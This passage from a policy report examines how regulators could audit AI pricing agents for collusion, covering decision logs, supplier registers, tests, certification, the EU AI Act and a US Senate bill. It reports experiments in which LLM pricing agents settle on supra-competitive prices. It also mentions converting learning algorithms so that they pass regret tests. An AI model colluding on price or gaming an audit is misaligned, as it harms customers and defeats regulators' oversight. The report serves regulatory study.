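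The seal makes the log hard to rewrite. If someone changed the price in record 48213, neither its code nor any later code would match. The chain could send the authority one code a day. The authority could not learn the chain's prices from the code, but it would notice if the chain later replaced that day's records.

Storing the records would be cheap. Suppose the chain has 50 hotels and sets prices once a day for five room types on each of the next 365 nights. That makes about 91,000 decisions a day. If each record takes 20 kilobytes, roughly 3,000 words of text, five years of records come to about 3.3 terabytes. At a typical cloud price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing them would cost less than $70 a month. The chain would spend far more on engineers to build and maintain the log.

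Old versions of simple learning systems are also easy to keep. The table of a Q-learning program in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues would take up about 27 kilobytes, so saving it every five minutes for a year would need less than 3 gigabytes. A large language model can take up hundreds of gigabytes, but it changes less often, and one stored copy can cover every customer who used that version.

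The developer holds the copy and may retire the model, so a duty on the hotel chain would have to extend to its contracts with the developer. Investment firms remain fully responsible for algorithms they buy or rent, and ESMA expects their contracts to give them access to data, test documents and records, and to let them switch the algorithm off without the supplier's consent. But a small hotel chain has little bargaining power with a large AI developer, so a direct duty on developers to keep retired versions for five years would be more reliable.

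A log can look complete and still be wrong, because the chain might enter a false cost or leave out a source of data. Investment firms have to compare their trading logs with the records of exchanges and brokers. An authority could similarly compare the chain's log with the prices that booking sites displayed. Even an accurate log would not show how the rival's system works.

### Disclosing suppliers and data sources

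The U.S. Senate's *Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Amy Klobuchar and eight other senators, would let the Justice Department or the FTC send a written request to anyone who uses or distributes a pricing algorithm. The recipient would have 30 days to report who developed the algorithm, what data it uses, where the data come from and whether a person reviews its prices. A senior officer would have to certify the report under penalty of perjury. These reports would help the agencies find out whether the same company's software sets prices for two hotels, which may not know this themselves.

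Enforcers would get a written report, not a copy of the system, although a press release from Senator Klobuchar's office, *Klobuchar, Colleagues Introduce Antitrust Legislation to Take on Algorithmic Price Fixing*, describes this as letting them audit the algorithm. The report has to explain the "rules or processes" behind the prices, but an officer who risks prosecution for a false statement will probably describe an opaque system in very general terms. It also has to list changes to the algorithm, but only those made after the request arrived, so if the authority asked in December, the chain would not have to say what had changed since March.

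The bill would also ban pricing algorithms that use competitors' non-public data or were trained on it. If competitors used the same banned algorithm, courts would presume they had an agreement. A hotel that had not developed or distributed the software could escape the presumption by proving it did not know about the data or could not reasonably have known. These rules would make hub-and-spoke cases easier to prove but would not affect agents that learn from public prices. The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker, *Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025*. It lapses if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

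In 2025 California prohibited firms from using, as part of a conspiracy, a shared pricing algorithm that draws on competitors' data, and from coercing others to adopt the algorithm's prices. New York passed a law the same year against algorithms that coordinate rents among landlords. Neither law requires firms to keep decision logs. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Marty and Warin, 2025) mentions another New York law, which requires online sellers to tell customers when a price is personalised. This disclosure may help shoppers decide whether to look elsewhere, but it gives competition authorities little evidence about collusion.

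An authority can send a request only if it knows whom to ask, which it could learn from a confidential register. Each firm above a certain size would name its pricing supplier, the underlying model and its main sources of data, and would update the entry when any of them changed. This might take a page a year. Suppose six hotels in Leeds use six different pricing companies, four of which rent the same language model. The register would reveal the shared model only if firms had to name the model as well as the supplier. It still would not show whether the shared model had raised prices, but the experiments by Keppo and colleagues suggest that markets with little variety among pricing agents deserve a closer look.

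### Tests before and during use

Because a pricing system can overcharge customers for years before anyone investigates it, firms could be required to test a system before first using it and again after each important change. In trading, ESMA suggests retesting after a firm retrains a machine-learning component, replaces a data feed or uses an algorithm in a new market. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. For an LLM agent, a new prompt or a supplier's switch to another model should count as an important change.

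The chain could run its agent in a simulated market against a copy of the agent and against other common pricing systems. It would check whether prices settled above the competitive level, then force a price cut and watch the reaction. In March 2026 the CMA suggested that firms using LLMs add explicit instructions against collusion and consider "linguistic stress testing prompts", which presumably means checking how the wording of a prompt affects prices. A firm that ignores this advice breaks no rule.

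Large platforms already run many tests. In its March 2021 response to the CMA, Google reported 464,065 experiments on its search engine in 2019, which led to more than 3,620 improvements. It argued that any review should start from a firm's own results. For such a company, a duty to keep the results would add little cost. But Google's tests measured whether users liked the changes, and an authority would also want to know whether the changes took customers away from rival sites.

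Testing a pricing agent need not be expensive either. Garra spent roughly $100 on model fees for a full set of market experiments, though a realistic simulation of Leeds hotels would also take an economist's time. The test would be only as reliable as the chain's guesses about customers and competitors. If the hotel opposite used a system the chain had not tested against, the two could still settle on high prices.

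### Whether instructions against collusion work

Garra's experiments offer some evidence on the CMA's second suggestion. They used DeepSeek-V3.1 and the two main prompts from the study by Fish and colleagues, the second of which mentions that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Garra compared three measures for lowering prices:

- a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market
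- a deduction from each agent's profit when prices were above the competitive level
- a third seller that chose its prices at random around $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers.

The deduction imitated the damages a cartel member might expect to pay. It equalled the chance of detection multiplied by the agent's accumulated overcharges. The agents received only their reduced profits, not the formula. Each figure in the table comes from the last 50 periods of seven 300-period runs.

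| Measure | Average price, first prompt | Runs above competitive price | Average price, second prompt | Runs above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | 7 of 7 | $1.40 | 2 of 7 |
| Warning | $1.58 | 6 of 7 | $1.45 | 4 of 7 |
| Expected damages | $1.51 | 3 of 7 | $1.43 | 2 of 7 |
| Third seller | $1.33 | 0 of 7 | $1.29 | 0 of 7 |

With the first prompt and no measure, the average price was 57% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The warning reduced that to 24%, and expected damages reduced it to 8%. Adding the third seller lowers the competitive price to about $1.38, so those results need a different comparison. Both average prices with the third seller were below $1.38.

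With the second prompt, the average price was higher with the warning than without it. Seven runs are too few to rule out chance, but a firm should not assume that such a warning always lowers prices. A duty to include one would cost firms almost nothing, and the log would prove that they had complied, but not whether the warning affected the agent's decisions.

Expected damages worked better with the first prompt, although they took less than 5% of the agents' profits by the end. Unlike real regulators, the simulated one knew the competitive price and could adjust the deduction in every period. Adding a third seller would be even harder, because an authority can remove barriers to entry but cannot order a new hotel to open. Garra calls the results exploratory because they come from one model and a small number of runs, but they suggest that regulators should rely less on what firms tell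 their agents and more on what the agents earn from high prices.

### A person who answers for the system

When the hotel manager says that the agent chose the price, an investigator may have nobody else to interview. It would help to apply the rule that someone must authorise each trading algorithm. The hotel chain would name a person to approve the agent before its first use and after each important change. That person would record which tests they had seen and why they accepted the results.

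This would give the authority evidence about what people at the chain knew, though it would not explain the £118. If a test had shown the agent charging 15% above the competitive level and the manager had approved it anyway, the chain could hardly claim that the outcome was unforeseeable. That would help to prove negligence if the conduct turned out to be illegal.

Requiring approval would mainly take up the time of someone senior enough to refuse it. Firms might instead give the job to a junior employee who signs whatever the engineers send. RTS 6 is meant to prevent this by requiring risk and compliance staff to have enough knowledge and authority to challenge the traders. A hotel with 30 employees may have no one with that knowledge and authority.

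### Independent certification

A firm that tests its own agent has an interest in the result. A supplier could instead be required to have an outside laboratory certify its software before selling it to competing firms. The laboratory might test the software by forcing price cuts in a simulated market. It could also use a regret test, since Hartline describes a standard way to convert weaker learning algorithms into ones designed to pass.

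Certification would spread the cost over all of a supplier's customers, but suppliers would have to wait for a test before releasing each new version. It would also be hard to decide what to certify. Prices depend so much on the prompt that an authority could learn little from a certificate for the model alone about a hotel that wrote its own prompt. If suppliers choose and pay the laboratory, they may choose a lenient one.

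Under RTS 6, a firm's risk staff write the annual validation report, any internal auditors check it, and senior management approves it. Outside certification is not required. A competition authority might reasonably start with the same approach and reserve independent tests for suppliers that serve many competitors in one market.

### Simpler systems and fewer inputs

An authority could avoid some of the difficulty by requiring systems that people can understand. It might order a hotel chain to price rooms with a published formula, such as a base price plus 70p for each room already booked. Or it could restrict only the model's inputs, as RealPage's settlement does with private data. Both seem most suitable as remedies in markets where an authority has already found a problem.

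Marty and Warin list other proposals, including adding some randomness to prices, banning software that reacts too quickly and uniformly to competitors, and preventing competitors from using the same pricing service. They also distinguish the natural opacity of complex systems from opacity that firms create on purpose, for example to make their offers harder to compare or to hinder regulators. A duty to use simpler systems would be easier to justify when the opacity is deliberate, because customers gain nothing from that kind of opacity.

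Requiring readable systems could be quite costly. A hotel with a simple formula might leave rooms empty on quiet nights when better software would have sold them cheaply. Readable systems can also produce high prices, as the two Amazon booksellers' one-line rules did. An auditor who understood the hotel's formula would still need to know how rivals responded to it.

### Where existing and proposed rules fall short

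The EU's AI Act contains many of the duties an auditor would want. Developers of "high-risk" AI systems must document what each system is designed to optimise, what data it uses and how they tested it, and must keep this documentation for ten years. The systems must log events automatically, and the developers and users who hold the logs must keep them for at least six months.

But the Act covers pricing only in a few areas. Its list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance and making decisions about workers' terms, which might cover software that sets couriers' pay. Ordinary systems for pricing hotel rooms, petrol or kettles are not on the list. Developers of general-purpose models have separate documentation duties, but their documents describe the model and not what a particular hotel told it to do. The national bodies that enforce the Act must report to competition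 authorities each year anything they find that could be relevant to competition law, which may give those authorities some indirect help.

| Duty | RTS 6 | AI Act, high-risk systems | US Senate bill | CMA's 2026 advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision log | Orders of high-frequency traders | Yes | No | No |
| Runnable old versions | Not expressly | Not expressly | No | No |
| Supplier and data sources | Firm must hold documentation | In the documentation | Yes, on request | Suggests checking the data |
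| Tests | Yes | Yes | No | Suggests them |
| Responsible person | Yes | Someone must oversee the system | An officer certifies the report | No |
| Outside certification | No | For a few systems | No | No |
| Limits on competitors' data | No | No | Bans non-public data | Warns against confidential data |

None of them clearly requires a firm to keep old versions of its AI in working order, although an auditor needs those versions for almost every experiment on a past decision.

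### Objections

Small firms have good reason to fear these duties. A petrol station that sells 1,000 litres a day at $1.50 a litre takes in about $550,000 a year and is unlikely to employ an engineer. The US bill would apply its public disclosure duty only to firms with annual revenue of at least $5 million, though its reporting duty has no such limit. A threshold like this would spare the station paperwork, but it would also exempt both stations in a town where drivers have no other place to buy petrol.

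For most small firms, it would be better to put the duty on the software supplier. A supplier could build one log for 5,000 stations, and the authority could get the records for a whole town from that log. This does not work for a shop that builds its own agent from a general chatbot, because the chatbot's developer may not know that anyone is using the model to set prices. An authority might have to exempt such shops until it has a reason to send a preservation order.

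Marty and Warin add that strict rules could discourage firms from adopting pricing tools that lower costs or benefit customers. They favour concentrating on markets with few sellers and transparent prices. That approach would again cover the two petrol stations while exempting most small shops, but firms would need to know in advance which markets were included.

In its response to the CMA, Google made a strong case for secrecy. After it disclosed that its search engine used links from other websites as a sign of quality, some website owners bought links instead of improving their sites. Google argued that detailed disclosure would help people manipulate its rankings and let rivals copy its work. It also wanted investigators to gather evidence in proportion to the problem and to avoid "undue burdens".

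Most of these objections concern disclosure to the public or competitors, which confidential filing would largely prevent. The US bill would exempt firms' reports from freedom of information requests. A firm could also keep its decision log in-house until an authority opens a case, which would limit what hackers could steal from the authority. Google's warning about overlapping rules is harder to dismiss, since a bank's pricing system might have to satisfy financial, AI and competition regulators. Those regulators could reduce the burden by accepting the same log.

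Google also proposed that firms voluntarily discuss important changes with regulators, without any finding of fault. These discussions could help a firm that is unsure about a new system, but a firm whose agent has found a profitable way to avoid price wars has little reason to volunteer. They therefore could not replace a duty to keep records.

The most serious objection to these duties is probably that they invite box-ticking. The chain could keep a perfect log, obtain a signature for every update and tell its agent not to collude while its guests continued to pay too much, and then cite the paperwork in its defence. Authorities can make empty compliance riskier by choosing past decisions at random and asking the firm to replay them. If 5% of the chain's records were incomplete, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Replays would show whether the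 records were usable, but an authority would still have to investigate the prices, and the law should not treat a good log as proof of innocence.

Disclosure can make coordination easier. Google told the CMA that giving its click and query data to rival search engines would lead to a "collusive outcome", because they would copy its results instead of competing to find better ones. Disclosure about pricing could create a similar problem. Under the US bill, a hotel above the revenue threshold would have to tell customers that an algorithm had set the price and name any outside company that developed or distributed it. A competing hotel could read the notice, choose the same software and expect the first hotel to match its price increases.

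The notice could say only that software had set the price, and the hotel could give the authority the supplier's name in confidence. But guests who wanted to sue would then find it harder to discover that competing hotels all used the same supplier.
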